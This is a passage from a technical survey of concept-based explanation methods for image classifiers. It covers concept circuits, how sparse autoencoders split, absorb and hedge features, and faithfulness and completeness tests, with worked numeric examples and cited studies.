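A layer's position in the network only partly determines how much it merges. In the station wagon comparison by Vielhaben and colleagues, five MCD concepts gave a completeness (η) of 0.89 for the original ResNet50, 0.49 for the version with newer training and 0.84 for Swin. The two ResNet50 networks have the same layers, so the difference must come from training. The newer training differs in several ways, most notably in using a loss that allows more than one label per image.

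Vielhaben and colleagues contradict themselves about which networks have narrow concepts. They first say that the original ResNet50 has narrower concepts, such as windows and roof, than the other two networks, whose concepts relate to broader views of the car. A few sentences later, they conclude that the original ResNet50 and Swin use broad concepts and the newer ResNet50 uses narrow ones.

The two statements could both be true if "narrow" meant size in the image in one place and share of the class's weight vector in the other. The original ResNet50's concepts would then each be small in the image but cover a large share of the weight vector. But the text doesn't make this distinction, and the descriptions of size come from looking at example pictures from one category. The completeness scores can't resolve this because they don't measure size in the image.

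Five concepts cover far more of the weight vector in one ResNet50 than in the other. Stronger merging could produce this pattern. Suppose the weight vector in the earlier example points only along the "retriever in general" activation. A single concept for the body then has η = 0.5 when a = 1 and η = 0.9 when a = 3, so a concept for one part covers more of the weight vector when the parts share more. Nobody has tested whether stronger merging explains the difference between the two ResNet50s.

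Swin's score is harder to compare because its feature vectors have 768 entries, while ResNet50's have 2,048. On average, 200 random directions would cover about 26% of Swin's squared weight and 10% of ResNet50's.

### Following a concept through the layers

CRAFT moves backwards from a late layer, so it can only divide concepts it has already found there. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) works forwards. It uses single channels (individual entries of the feature vector), the most restricted of the four definitions of a concept given earlier. A circuit is a set of channels in successive layers that appear to carry the same feature.

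The method starts from one image and selects channels whose activation on it ranks in the top 1% across the whole dataset. For each starting channel, it then looks for partners in the next layer with two scores:

- **Sensitivity.** The method sets the starting channel to zero and measures how far each channel in the next layer drops.
- **Semantic flow.** It compares the images that activate the two channels most strongly and calculates what share of the first channel's images also appear in the second channel's set.

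The method links the channels if both scores are high enough, then repeats the search from each new channel until it finds no more links. Each starting channel gives its own circuit. A picture of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits in ResNet50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. Because the search doesn't start from the class score, it can include features that have little to do with the category.

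The examples suggest that later layers can give concepts that cover more of the image but have more specific meanings. For a peacock, one circuit began with general blue tones, narrowed to blue scales and textured blue surfaces, and ended with blue patterns on decorative objects. In a network trained on bird species, a circuit for "red and orange" began with part of the bird and later covered the whole bird. These are selected examples with descriptions written by hand, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

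Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits on 100 images by setting all the circuits' channels to zero. The class score fell from 18.2 to 9.6 on average across four convolutional networks. Removing the same number of random channels lowered it only to 15.9, and removing channels outside the circuits only to 16.6, so the circuits contain channels that are important for classification. But the test removed all of an image's circuits together, so the score would have fallen by the same amount whether the method had divided those channels into 5 circuits or 50.

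In a study with 33 participants, people rated the circuits 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image and 4.0 for covering its different concepts. About 70% thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than *Visual Concept Connectome*, which links concept vectors from different layers for one category at a time.

The number of circuits depends on the thresholds, much as the number of concepts in other methods depends on k. Starting from the top 10% of channels instead of the top 1% gives more circuits, some of them less relevant to the image. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that strict thresholds for linking channels can spread one concept over several circuits.

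## Why do sparse autoencoders split some concepts and merge others?

Most of the methods covered so far return between five and a few dozen concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can return thousands, and it usually learns them from all categories together. Even with room for so many, SAEs merge some concepts and split others. The two terms of their training loss explain most of this behaviour.

### Training the dictionary

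An SAE first computes an activation for every latent from a feature vector x, then uses those activations to rebuild x:

z = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Σ_i z_i d_i + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The matrix E and the thresholds e form the encoder, with one row of E for each latent. The vectors d_i form the dictionary, and b is a constant vector. Each latent therefore has an encoder row, which determines when it fires, and a dictionary direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. These two vectors can point in different directions.

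Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

averaged over many feature vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. The dictionary directions usually have length one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty simply by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, instead enforced sparsity by keeping only the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. In this "top-k" version, k is the number of latents that can be active at once, not the number of concepts in the dictionary.

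### Why a wider dictionary splits

Suppose a network represents pale fur and dark fur by two equally common vectors of length one, 37° apart, like fur and head in the earlier example. Here are three dictionaries that could represent them.

| Dictionary | Latents needed | Summed activation | Energy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fur", along the shared direction | 1 | 0.95 | 10% |
| "Fur", plus one latent for each shade's difference from it | 3 | 1.26 | none |
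| "Pale fur" and "dark fur" | 2 | 1.00 | none |

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has room for only one latent, it has to use the broad one, "fur". If it has room for two, it can remove the reconstruction error by replacing "fur" with two narrow latents, only one of which is active at a time. A dictionary with the general "fur" latent and two corrections might be the most informative for a person, but it needs three latents and has a higher sparsity penalty.

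If every latent's direction has length one, the activations used to rebuild a vector must add up to at least the vector's length, because a path of several steps is never shorter than a straight line. They add up to exactly that length only if all the active latents point in the same direction as the vector. So among dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly, the one with the smallest total activation has a separate latent for every distinct direction in the data, as far as its width allows.

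Combinations of concepts can get their own latents for the same reason. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a "red triangle" latent that replaces "red" and "triangle". If those two features are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the sparsity penalty is 1.41 with the combined latent and 2 with the separate ones.

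This argument holds even if the network does not treat the narrow concepts as separate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Makelov and colleagues in which the data were two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there were exactly two things to find. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents still had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for every penalty weight up to about 7. A wide SAE can therefore keep splitting a feature that has no real divisions left, much as k-means with three clusters cuts an even gradient into thirds.

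Splitting doesn't always do harm. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied language models and found one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They point out that both are easy to identify and that either level of detail may be more useful, depending on the purpose. A person who finds both can add them together.

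### Absorption, or the bird latent that ignores hens

Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent remains and looks correct. Suppose "bird" has direction w₁ and a hen adds direction w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are orthogonal unit vectors. A position shows a bird other than a hen with probability 0.3, a hen with probability 0.2, and otherwise no bird. The feature vector is w₁ for birds other than hens, w₁ + w₂ for hens, and zero when there is no bird.

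| Dictionary | Activation on other birds | Activation on hens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bird" (w₁) and "hen" (w₂) | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.3 + 2(0.2) = 0.70 |
| "Bird but not hen" (w₁) and combined "hen" ((w₁ + w₂)/√2) | 1 | 1.414 | 0.3 + 1.414(0.2) = 0.58 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every vector perfectly, but the second has a 17% lower penalty. It changes the encoder row of the bird latent from w₁ to w₁ − w₂, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 on hens and 1 on other birds. The latent's dictionary direction is still w₁. Its strongest examples would all show birds, so an analyst would call it "bird", but it would miss two in every five birds.

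Training can reach this solution gradually. If the encoder row is w₁ − 0.5w₂ and the hen latent carries half of the bird direction, the summed activation on a hen is 1.62, already below 2, and it keeps falling as the hen latent takes on more of the bird direction. The straight-line argument also shows that no perfect reconstruction can have a penalty below 0.58. Real training allows some error in exchange for a lower penalty, so this doesn't prove that every SAE reaches this solution. Shi and colleagues caution similarly about their own version of the derivation, which doesn't fix the length of the directions.

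A top-k autoencoder has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but using the combined latent for a hen fills one of the k places instead of two, which leaves a place for another feature. A general latent can also be inactive on an image with many features because k other latents have higher scores. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They also prove that one ReLU latent can pick out a set of inputs exactly only if a flat boundary can separate that set from all other inputs. In the bird example, both "bird" and "bird but not hen" meet this condition, so a latent could represent either, and the sparsity penalty determines which one it learns.

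Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with a second, the latent for the second feature stopped firing whenever the first was present. The latents for the other two features stayed correct.

They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One latent detected words that start with "S" fairly well, scoring 0.81 out of 1, but it did not fire on the word "short". A latent for "short" fired instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting this latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for "S" as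 the first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, so that component caused the effect.

Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones, with average rates up to about 0.35. Those rates come from a single spelling task and, as Shi and colleagues note, depend on three thresholds set by hand. We can't use them to estimate how often a "dog" latent in an image classifier fails to activate on poodles.

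### Hedging, the opposite failure

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that in narrow dictionaries, one latent mixes correlated features. So even if absorption gets worse as a dictionary widens, a narrower one is not necessarily safer.

The bird example shows why. Suppose the autoencoder has only one latent. If it points along w₁, it rebuilds the bird part of every vector but misses the hen part, so the average squared error is 0.2. If it instead points along (0.89, 0.45), which is two parts bird to one part hen, the error falls to 0.1, even though this direction doesn't exactly match any bird. PCA would also find this direction first if the mean were not subtracted. Hedging is the same merging that PCA and NMF show when k is small, and it comes from the squared error that all these methods minimise.

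A heavier sparsity penalty doesn't fix this case, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same positions as a pure bird latent would. Raising the penalty can help when two features are only loosely correlated. In an experiment where each feature sometimes occurred alone, a penalty weight of 0.001 produced a mixed latent, while a weight of 0.1 produced a latent for one feature only. When two features tended not to occur together, the single latent represented one feature minus some of the other. When the SAE had a latent for each feature, it learned both correctly, whether they were correlated or mutually exclusive.

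| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Gets worse in | wider dictionaries | narrower dictionaries |
| Relation it needs | one feature occurs only with the other | any correlation |
| "Bird" latent in the example | silent on hens | partly a hen latent |

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging, in which latents mix in features that have no latent of their own, in SAEs for language models. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. For comparison, they trained a copy without the new latents on the same text. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should shift more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. This shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It was smaller in wider SAEs but still present at 65,536 latents, the most they tried.

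In one example, researchers added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it learned to respond to style sheets in the code of web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

So changing the width reduces one error but increases the other. A dictionary can also have both errors at once, since common features may have enough latents to absorb each other while rare features have to share latents.

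### Parts of the same object

These measurements of absorption and hedging come from language models and artificial data, so applying them to object parts is an inference. Suppose a classifier has one feature that is active all over a dog and another that is active only on its head. These features are related in the same way as bird and hen, because every position on the head is also a position on the dog. If the head takes up two fifths of the dog's positions, the same numbers apply.

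A dictionary with one latent for the dog would then give activations of 0.89 on the body and 1.34 on the head. Its heatmap would cover the whole animal and be brightest at the head. A dictionary with two latents could have a "dog" latent whose heatmap stops at the neck and a combined "dog's head" latent. An analyst who saw the "dog" heatmap that stops at the neck might reasonably conclude that the network has a concept for the body, when the underlying feature covers the entire dog.

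Wheels and windows, by contrast, rarely share a grid position, so they are almost mutually exclusive in the training data of an SAE trained on grid positions. The artificial data suggest that a narrow dictionary would be more likely to subtract some "window" from its wheel latent than to add it. As with PCA, a merged "wheel and window" latent is more plausible when the SAE is trained on one averaged vector per image.

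### Dictionaries trained on image models

Direct evidence from image classifiers is more limited and consists mostly of examples. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the early layers of that classifier, with two to eight times as many latents as activations. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE represented it mainly with three latents, two that each responded to a single orientation and one that still responded to both.

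Gorton suspected that the double-curve latent was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with heavier sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve latent weakened and the two single-curve latents grew stronger. This follows from the straight-line argument if the two curves seldom occur together, because a latent that points directly along one curve can rebuild it with the smallest sparsity penalty. The sparsity weight can therefore change how finely a dictionary divides a feature even when the dictionary's width stays the same.

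Another neuron in the same layer responded to edges with fur on one side. The SAE appeared to split it into a general edge latent and a fur-specific latent for the same orientation. The second is a special case of the first, as hen is of bird, so this pair would be a good place to look for absorption. Gorton doesn't report whether the general latent still fires on furry edges.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) studied five later layers of the same network. Each SAE had 16 times as many latents as activations, and 32 latents could be active at once. In the earlier of these layers, many latents responded to animals in a particular pose or place, such as animals facing left. In the later ones, some responded to animal parts and others to particular dog breeds. In one example, latents for left-facing and right-facing animals fed into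 a more general animal latent, which fed into latents for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs.

All five SAEs used the same settings relative to the size of their layer, so these differences more likely reflect the layers than the dictionaries. But Bozoukov trained on only the ten positions with the largest activations in each image, which saves computing time on backgrounds but could leave out parts to which the network responds weakly. Bozoukov's examples, like Gorton's, are selected, and neither study trained SAEs of several widths on the same layer to see whether broad latents split.

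*ConceptScope* shows most clearly what a very wide dictionary contains, although it studies CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, rather than a classifier trained on category labels. At its second-to-last layer, CLIP represents each image as 256 patch vectors and a class token, each with 1,024 numbers. The researchers trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on this layer, using about 1.28 million ImageNet images.

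For cars, the latents included seat belts, gauges, bumpers, rear-view mirrors, grills and car accidents. For dogs, they included puppies, groups of dogs and leashes. These lists include much smaller parts than the "windows and livery" that MCD found for the police van, and nobody had to set the number of concepts for each category.

However, the way *ConceptScope* selects and names its latents also makes them look finer. It keeps only 3,103 of its 32,768 latents. One filter removes latents whose activation never exceeds 0.5, and another removes those whose average activation exceeds 0.1, on the grounds that latents active in so many images are hard to interpret. A latent for "animal" or "fur" could easily fail the second filter. GPT-4o then names each remaining latent from the five images that activate it most strongly, and is instructed to use two or three specific words. If those five images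 all show airliners, a general aircraft latent could be named "commercial airplanes".

*ConceptScope* also measured how well the best single latent for each labelled attribute detects it. The average F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.83 for objects and 0.57 for textures. The low score for textures could mean that narrower latents fire in place of the best latent on some images. It could equally mean that CLIP represents textures poorly, which is the explanation the researchers favour. Telling these apart would require checking whether related latents fire on the images that the best latent misses.

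### Attempts to fix it

Several remedies from 2026 change the training so that general latents keep their specific cases. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, blame the fact that the usual loss looks at one input at a time. Nothing in it requires the SAE to use the same latent for "bird" on different inputs. Their method, consistency regularisation, adds a penalty calculated over a whole batch of inputs:

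1. For each latent, find the other latent whose dictionary direction is most similar.
2. For both latents, square the activations across the batch, add them up and take the square root.
3. Add the two results and multiply by the squared cosine between the two directions.

Suppose that, of ten positions, two show hens, three show other birds and five show neither. With separate latents, step 2 gives √5 for "bird" and √2 for "hen", a total of 3.65. With absorption it gives √3 and 2, a total of 3.73. The separate latents now have the lower total, but only by 2%. Most of their advantage in this example comes from the cosine penalty in step 3. The separate directions are perpendicular, so their penalty is zero, while the absorbed pair has a squared cosine of 0.5 and a penalty of 1.87.

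Jin and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents, about 100 of them active at a time. The table gives averages over five training runs. The baseline applies top-k across each batch. The orthogonality penalty discourages similar directions without considering activations, and nested training requires small subsets of the dictionary to work on their own.

| Training method | Absorption rate | Average cosine with the most similar latent | Latents per first-letter concept |
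|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.19 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| Consistency regularisation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Nested training | 0.04 | 0.19 | 1.07 |

Consistency regularisation cut absorption by about two thirds without worsening reconstruction. It beat the plain orthogonality penalty by less than the variation between runs, which fits the arithmetic above. The evidence on splitting is weak because the baseline used only 1.10 latents per letter and so had hardly any splitting to remove. Nested training had the least absorption but slightly worse reconstruction, and Chanin and colleagues found that its small inner dictionaries hedge more. *Tree SAE* (2026) also tries to build the hierarchy into the dictionary.

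Martin-Linares and Ling start from a nested SAE and select latents by their estimated effect on the language model's next-word predictions. After each round of training, they rank the general latents by this effect, keep the smallest group that accounts for 90% of the total, and train again around that group. After seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B, a stable core of 197 latents remained in a dictionary of about 65,000. The same procedure could in principle rank an image classifier's latents by their effect on class scores.

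Jin and colleagues acknowledge that consistency regularisation may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar, which is a clear risk for object parts. The directions for a retriever's head and body could have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because both are furry. The penalty would then treat their latents as probable duplicates, and might merge them or push them towards right angles, with the same drawbacks as the orthogonality constraint. Mencattini and colleagues did test their spatial penalty on a vision transformer, but it addresses splitting across a region, not absorption.

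### Can a dictionary with absorption still be right?

Absorption is an error only if the network itself has a general "bird" feature that includes hens. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that a network can merge correlated features, and that a dictionary with the same merged latents then describes the network correctly, even though it doesn't match the features that generated the data.

The objection also applies to absorption. In the bird example, the only feature vectors are zero, w₁ and w₁ + w₂. A network that had learned hens as a separate concept, and no general concept of a bird, could produce exactly the same vectors. Both dictionaries reconstruct these vectors perfectly and so give the same class scores, which means we can't tell from the activations or the reconstruction error which description is right.

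If later layers respond to the w₁ component of the vectors in the same way for hens and for other birds, then "bird" is a real unit of the network's computation and the absorbed dictionary hides it. The experiment on the word "short" suggests that a general component can be such a unit, since the latent lost its effect on spelling once the general "starts with S" component was removed. But the experiment covered one latent in one language model, and the researchers obtained the general direction by training a classifier on labelled words.

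In this example, someone who uses the "bird" latent to find pictures of birds will miss the hens, whatever the network's own concepts are. Someone who wants to rebuild the activations or account for a class score can still do so accurately, as long as they count every latent. The hens can also be found by taking the inner product of each feature vector with the "bird" latent's dictionary direction, which is still w₁, because the result is 1 for hens and other birds alike. In a real dictionary, where thousands of directions overlap, the inner product would also pick up some activation from unrelated features.

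## Do the concepts account for the classifier's decision?

In the bird example, both dictionaries give the same class scores, whether or not the "bird" latent fires on hens. Researchers still check concepts against the classifier's output, because a feature can be prominent in the activations but barely affect the prediction. In their 2023 framework for concept methods, Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard on a lawn. Grass may help a lot to reconstruct the activations but hardly matter for recognising the dog.

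### Deleting and inserting concepts

A deletion test ranks the concepts by importance, removes them one at a time from the top, and records the class score or the accuracy after each step. An insertion test starts with no concepts and adds them back. If the concepts and their ranking are faithful to the classifier, the deletion curve should fall early and the insertion curve rise early. Papers usually report the area under the curve.

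The tester can remove a concept from the pixels or from the activations. To remove it from the pixels, the tester covers or fills the region where the concept is active and runs the whole network again. To remove it from the activations, the tester writes them as a sum of concept vectors, sets that concept's coefficient to zero, and passes the rebuilt activations through the remaining layers. Suppose a retriever's score consists of 4 from its head, 3 from its fur and 1 from the lawn. Deleting these concepts from the activations in that order lowers the score from 8 to 4, 1 and 0, and inserting them in the same order raises it from 0 to 4, 7 and 8.

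Removing a concept from the pixels and removing it from the activations can give different results when concepts overlap. Blanking out the pixels where "fur" is active also blanks out much of the head, while setting the fur coefficient to zero leaves whatever the head has besides fur. However, the activation-space curve starts from the rebuilt score instead of the classifier's real score, so it doesn't measure the effect of the part of the activations that no concept captures.

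### How removal creates unnatural inputs

Kumar and Ahuja object that it is unclear what deleting a concept should mean, and that the result is not guaranteed to be a natural input. When a concept is deleted from the pixels, inpainting avoids the artificial edges of a grey patch, but even a perfect fill can leave a headless dog on a lawn, which the network never saw in training. If accuracy then falls, the cause may be the missing head or the unnatural image.

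The problem is harder to see in activation space. In the earlier example with snout, fur and paws, deleting PCA's whole-dog concept from a head leaves (0.5, 0, −0.5), and a layer that sets negative activations to zero cannot produce that vector. NMF avoids negative values, but deleting all its concepts leaves a vector of zeros, which an ordinary photograph is unlikely to produce. It is also debatable whether zero means "absent". Kumar and Ahuja note that averaging over the values a feature could plausibly take would be more accurate, but this takes a lot of computation in so many dimensions.

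At the last layer, the unnatural vector left by deleting a concept does little harm to the class score, because only a weighted sum follows. Deleting a concept with coefficient u and vector c lowers the score by exactly u(c · w), where w is the class's weight vector, however unnatural the remaining vector is. Because this drop follows from arithmetic alone, the test can't fail in an informative way. At an earlier layer, the drop depends on how the rest of the network responds, so the unnatural input is a real concern there.

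### How much does each concept matter?

A deletion test needs a ranking of concepts, and ACE ranks them by TCAV score. This score is the fraction of images for which the directional derivative (gradient of the class score) · c is positive, where c is the concept's direction, so it ignores the derivative's size. At the last layer, the gradient is the class weight vector w for every image, so every concept's TCAV score is either 0 or 1, and the score can't rank two concepts that both raise the class score. At earlier layers the gradient varies between images, but Fel and colleagues argue in the CRAFT paper that it also gets noisier with distance from the output.

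CRAFT uses the total Sobol index instead. It draws a random number M between 0 and 1 for every concept, multiplies each coefficient by its number, and computes the resulting class score Y. After many draws, the index of concept i is

S_i = E[Var(Y | all M except M_i)] / Var(Y).

The index for concept i is the variance of the score when only M_i varies, averaged over many settings of the other concepts' numbers and divided by the variance when all the numbers vary. If the score is 4M₁ + 3M₂, where M₁ is for head and M₂ is for fur, the indices are 16/25 and 9/25, or 64% and 36%. If the score is the product M₁M₂, so that the classifier needs both concepts, each index is 57%. These add up to more than 100% because the interaction counts for both concepts.

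Fel and colleagues compared the two rankings on more than 100,000 images by deleting and inserting concepts in activation space. The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves, and the result also held for PCA and two other factorisations. This is decent evidence for the ranking, but each comparison changed only the order of the concepts.

The ranking of concepts depends on granularity. Suppose a method splits the head, which contributed 4, into a snout and ears that contribute 2 each, while fur still contributes 3. The Sobol indices become 24% for the snout, 24% for the ears and 53% for fur. Fur is now the most important concept, although nothing in the classifier has changed. Ranking by the plain contributions also puts fur first. A classifier may therefore appear to rely "mostly on fur" only because the method split the head and left the fur whole.

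### Extraction and importance in one framework

In Fel and colleagues' framework, finding concepts is dictionary learning, the A ≈ UW problem from earlier, and estimating their importance is attribution. Attribution methods normally score pixels by their effect on the output. The framework applies them to concept coefficients instead, which turns seven existing methods into new ways of scoring concepts.

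For the first step, Fel and colleagues compared three extraction methods on the last layer of several networks. The table gives the ResNet50 results, averaged over ten ImageNet categories. Lower is better in the last three columns.

| Method | Coefficients equal to zero | Change in concepts between subsets of the data | Distance between the distributions of real and rebuilt activations | Distance from a rebuilt vector to the closest real ones |
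|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0% | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| k-means | 95% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 44% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

They prefer NMF as a compromise. The last column comes closest to measuring whether the vectors look natural, and PCA does worst, as expected from its negative values. But that column covers only complete reconstructions, before any deletion, so it can't show how natural the vectors are halfway through a deletion curve. None of these columns involves the class score.

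For the second step, they ran deletion and insertion at four depths of ResNet50. They added a third test, which removes random groups of concepts and correlates the change in output with the summed importance of each group. Layers near the output did better on all three tests. The paper also proves that at the last layer, four of the importance methods are optimal on all three tests. One of them is occlusion, which removes each concept in turn and records the drop in output. Contributions at that layer add up, so the deletion curve falls fastest if the largest is removed first. The Sobol index isn't guaranteed to be optimal, because it squares the contributions and so can rank a concept that lowers the score above one that raises it.

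The theorem gives the best order for deleting the concepts in a given set. It doesn't compare different sets, such as "dog" and "head plus fur", so it can't be used to choose between them.

A concept's importance can also vary between images of the same category. For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. In images where "pile of round, yellow objects" was the most important concept, the classifier was right only 40% of the time. Averaging importance over the whole category would hide this second group.

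### Two kinds of completeness

Even a concept with a large effect may be only a small part of the story. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore asked how much of a classifier's accuracy a whole set of concepts can recover. They discard the activations, keep only each concept's strength at each position, and train a small network to turn these strengths back into activations. The original classifier's remaining layers then make the prediction. Completeness is

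(accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the classifier − chance).

Random guessing among 50 animal categories is right 2% of the time. If the classifier is right 90% of the time and predictions from the concepts alone are right 81% of the time, completeness is (81 − 2)/(90 − 2), or about 0.90.

The score η from Vielhaben and colleagues' 2023 paper measures how much of the class weight vector the concepts cover, without using any pictures. The two measures can disagree in both directions:

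- A "savanna" concept could be perpendicular to the zebra weight vector and so add nothing to η. If most of the savanna pictures show zebras, the small network can still learn to turn savanna into zebra activations, and recovered accuracy rises.
- A direction that is never active in a picture can raise η, but it recovers no accuracy.

Recovered accuracy is also lenient, because the right category only has to rank first. It compares predictions with the true labels, so a set of concepts could score 1 even if its predictions were wrong on different images from the classifier's. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, avoid this by comparing predictions with the classifier's own outputs.

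Yeh and colleagues divide the credit for completeness among the concepts using ConceptSHAP, which adapts the Shapley value from game theory. For each concept, it measures how much completeness rises when that concept is added to every possible subset of the others, then averages these gains so that every order of adding concepts counts equally. They illustrate the benefit with a classifier that determines whether an odd number of features is present. With all but one of the features known, the best guess is no better than chance, so completeness stays at 0 until the last concept is added. ConceptSHAP gives every concept an equal share in this case, whereas a rule that adds concepts until the gain levels off would stop at once.

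Yeh and colleagues also search for concepts that maximise completeness, with extra terms that keep each concept close to its example patches and distinct from the other concepts. They tested this on artificial pictures with up to 15 shapes, of which only 5 determined the labels. Participants who looked at the example patches identified all 5 relevant shapes with this method, and on average 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 with a patch-based version of ACE. This is good evidence that using the classifier's output helps to find what the classifier relies on, but it doesn't show how finely the method divides concepts, because the researchers asked for exactly five concepts and the shapes were separate objects by design.

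In a test on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the method was set to find 70 concepts, and 53 remained after near-duplicates were removed. Grass was rated important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. The classifier may well rely on grass, but the small network could also have learned that grass is a useful clue, as in the savanna example.

### Do interventions have the predicted effect?

A more demanding test is to predict how changing a concept will affect the classifier's output, then make the change and check. Yeh and colleagues' 2022 review describes a classifier that separates cats from dogs purely by colour, where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. A "cat" vector learned from these pictures lies close to "white", so its TCAV score suggests that the classifier uses cat features. But turning a white cat into a white dog would not change the classifier's output.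 This experiment requires a generative model that can change the animal while keeping its colour. Changing one feature without the other is hard to guarantee when they are correlated, as with a retriever's head and fur.

In 2025, Bhusal and colleagues compared three NMF methods on ImageNet by inserting and deleting concepts in activation space. They define both the insertion and deletion scores so that higher is better.

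| Method | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, ResNet-34 | Insertion, MobileNetV2 | Deletion, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.916 | 0.346 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.886 | 0.646 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.974 | 0.882 |

FACE scores best throughout in the paper that introduces it, though its training already penalises changes to the classifier's predictions, which is close to what the test measures. The deletion scores differ far more than the insertion scores. The methods with higher deletion scores also gave sparser explanations, which put most of the weight on a few concepts. Part of the gain might therefore come from coarser concepts, and the scores alone can't rule this out.

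Kůr and colleagues compared the predicted and actual effects of concepts at the end of ResNet50. With four methods that rebuild activations as weighted sums, the concepts' separate contributions added up almost exactly to the rebuilt class score, as they mathematically must. With a non-linear decoder, contributions measured by adding or removing one concept at a time missed the total by 0.8 to 4.5 points on average.

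They also proved that an explanation's error in the class scores is at most the reconstruction error times a constant that depends on the classifier. On 25,000 ImageNet images, the actual error was about a quarter of this limit for averaged activations and a tenth for the grid. Much of what the concepts failed to rebuild lay in directions that have little effect on the last layer's output. A small reconstruction error therefore guarantees accurate scores, but a large one may still change the scores very little.

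### A coarse and a fine set with the same score

Suppose the last layer has two activations, one for a dog's head and one for its body, and the class weight vector is w = (1, 1). In a picture of a dog on a lawn, both activations are 4, so the class score is 8. The head and the body each cover 20% of the pixels, and the lawn adds nothing to the score. One method finds a single "dog" direction, (0.71, 0.71), and another finds two directions, "head" (1, 0) and "body" (0, 1).

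| Test | "Dog" | "Head" and "body" |
|---|---|---|
| η | 1 | 1 |
| Class score recovered | 8 out of 8 | 8 out of 8 |
| Area under the deletion curve, by number of concepts removed (lower is better) | 4 | 8 |
| Area under the deletion curve, by share of pixels removed (lower is better) | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Both sets recover the class score on every other picture too. A close-up of the head with strengths (7, 1) also scores 8. The "dog" concept rebuilds it as (4, 4), which gives the right score but the wrong strengths. Reconstruction error would reveal the difference, but it would also penalise mistakes that don't affect the classifier's output.

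The third row shows the whole-object loophole. The "dog" set ranks first because deleting its only concept removes the whole class score. For any category, a single concept that points along the weight vector has η = 1 and gives the steepest possible deletion curve, but it provides no information beyond the class score.

A set of concepts can also score higher on completeness just by being larger. The 2,048 channels of ResNet50's last layer span the layer's whole activation space, so they reach any completeness target without grouping anything into a recognisable feature. Smaller sets show the same trend. When Kůr and colleagues went from 5 to 25 to 50 concepts, the errors in the activations and in the class scores fell for all five methods they tried.

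### What counting pixels or fixing the number repairs

Plotting accuracy against the share of pixels removed, as Vielhaben and colleagues did, removes the automatic advantage of larger concepts. In the table, this changes a clear win for "dog" into a tie. If the head covers only 10% of the pixels and the body 30%, with the same contributions, the area for the fine set drops to 1.2 and it wins.

That seems fair, since the fine set has located the part that matters most per pixel, but divisions finer than parts are rewarded too. Deleting single grid cells in order of contribution per pixel gives a curve at least as steep as any grouping of those cells, and that ranking is an ordinary heatmap. The whole-object concept fails Vielhaben and colleagues' further check, that accuracy keeps falling after the first deletion, but arbitrary divisions can pass it. If the left and right halves of the dog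 each contributed 4, they would pass as easily as the head and the body.

Kumar and Ahuja gave every method five concepts, which stops a method from doing better just by adding more. But the concepts could still differ in size, so MCD had more directions than ICE. A method could also put the whole object into one concept and leave the other four nearly unused, which is roughly what PCA did in the flipping experiment.

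Repeating the comparison with several different numbers of concepts is better, because it shows whether one method stays ahead at every level of detail. It still doesn't establish which level to use, because the error usually keeps shrinking as the number of concepts grows, and where to stop depends on how much error one is willing to accept.

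## Do the concepts match what people see and name?

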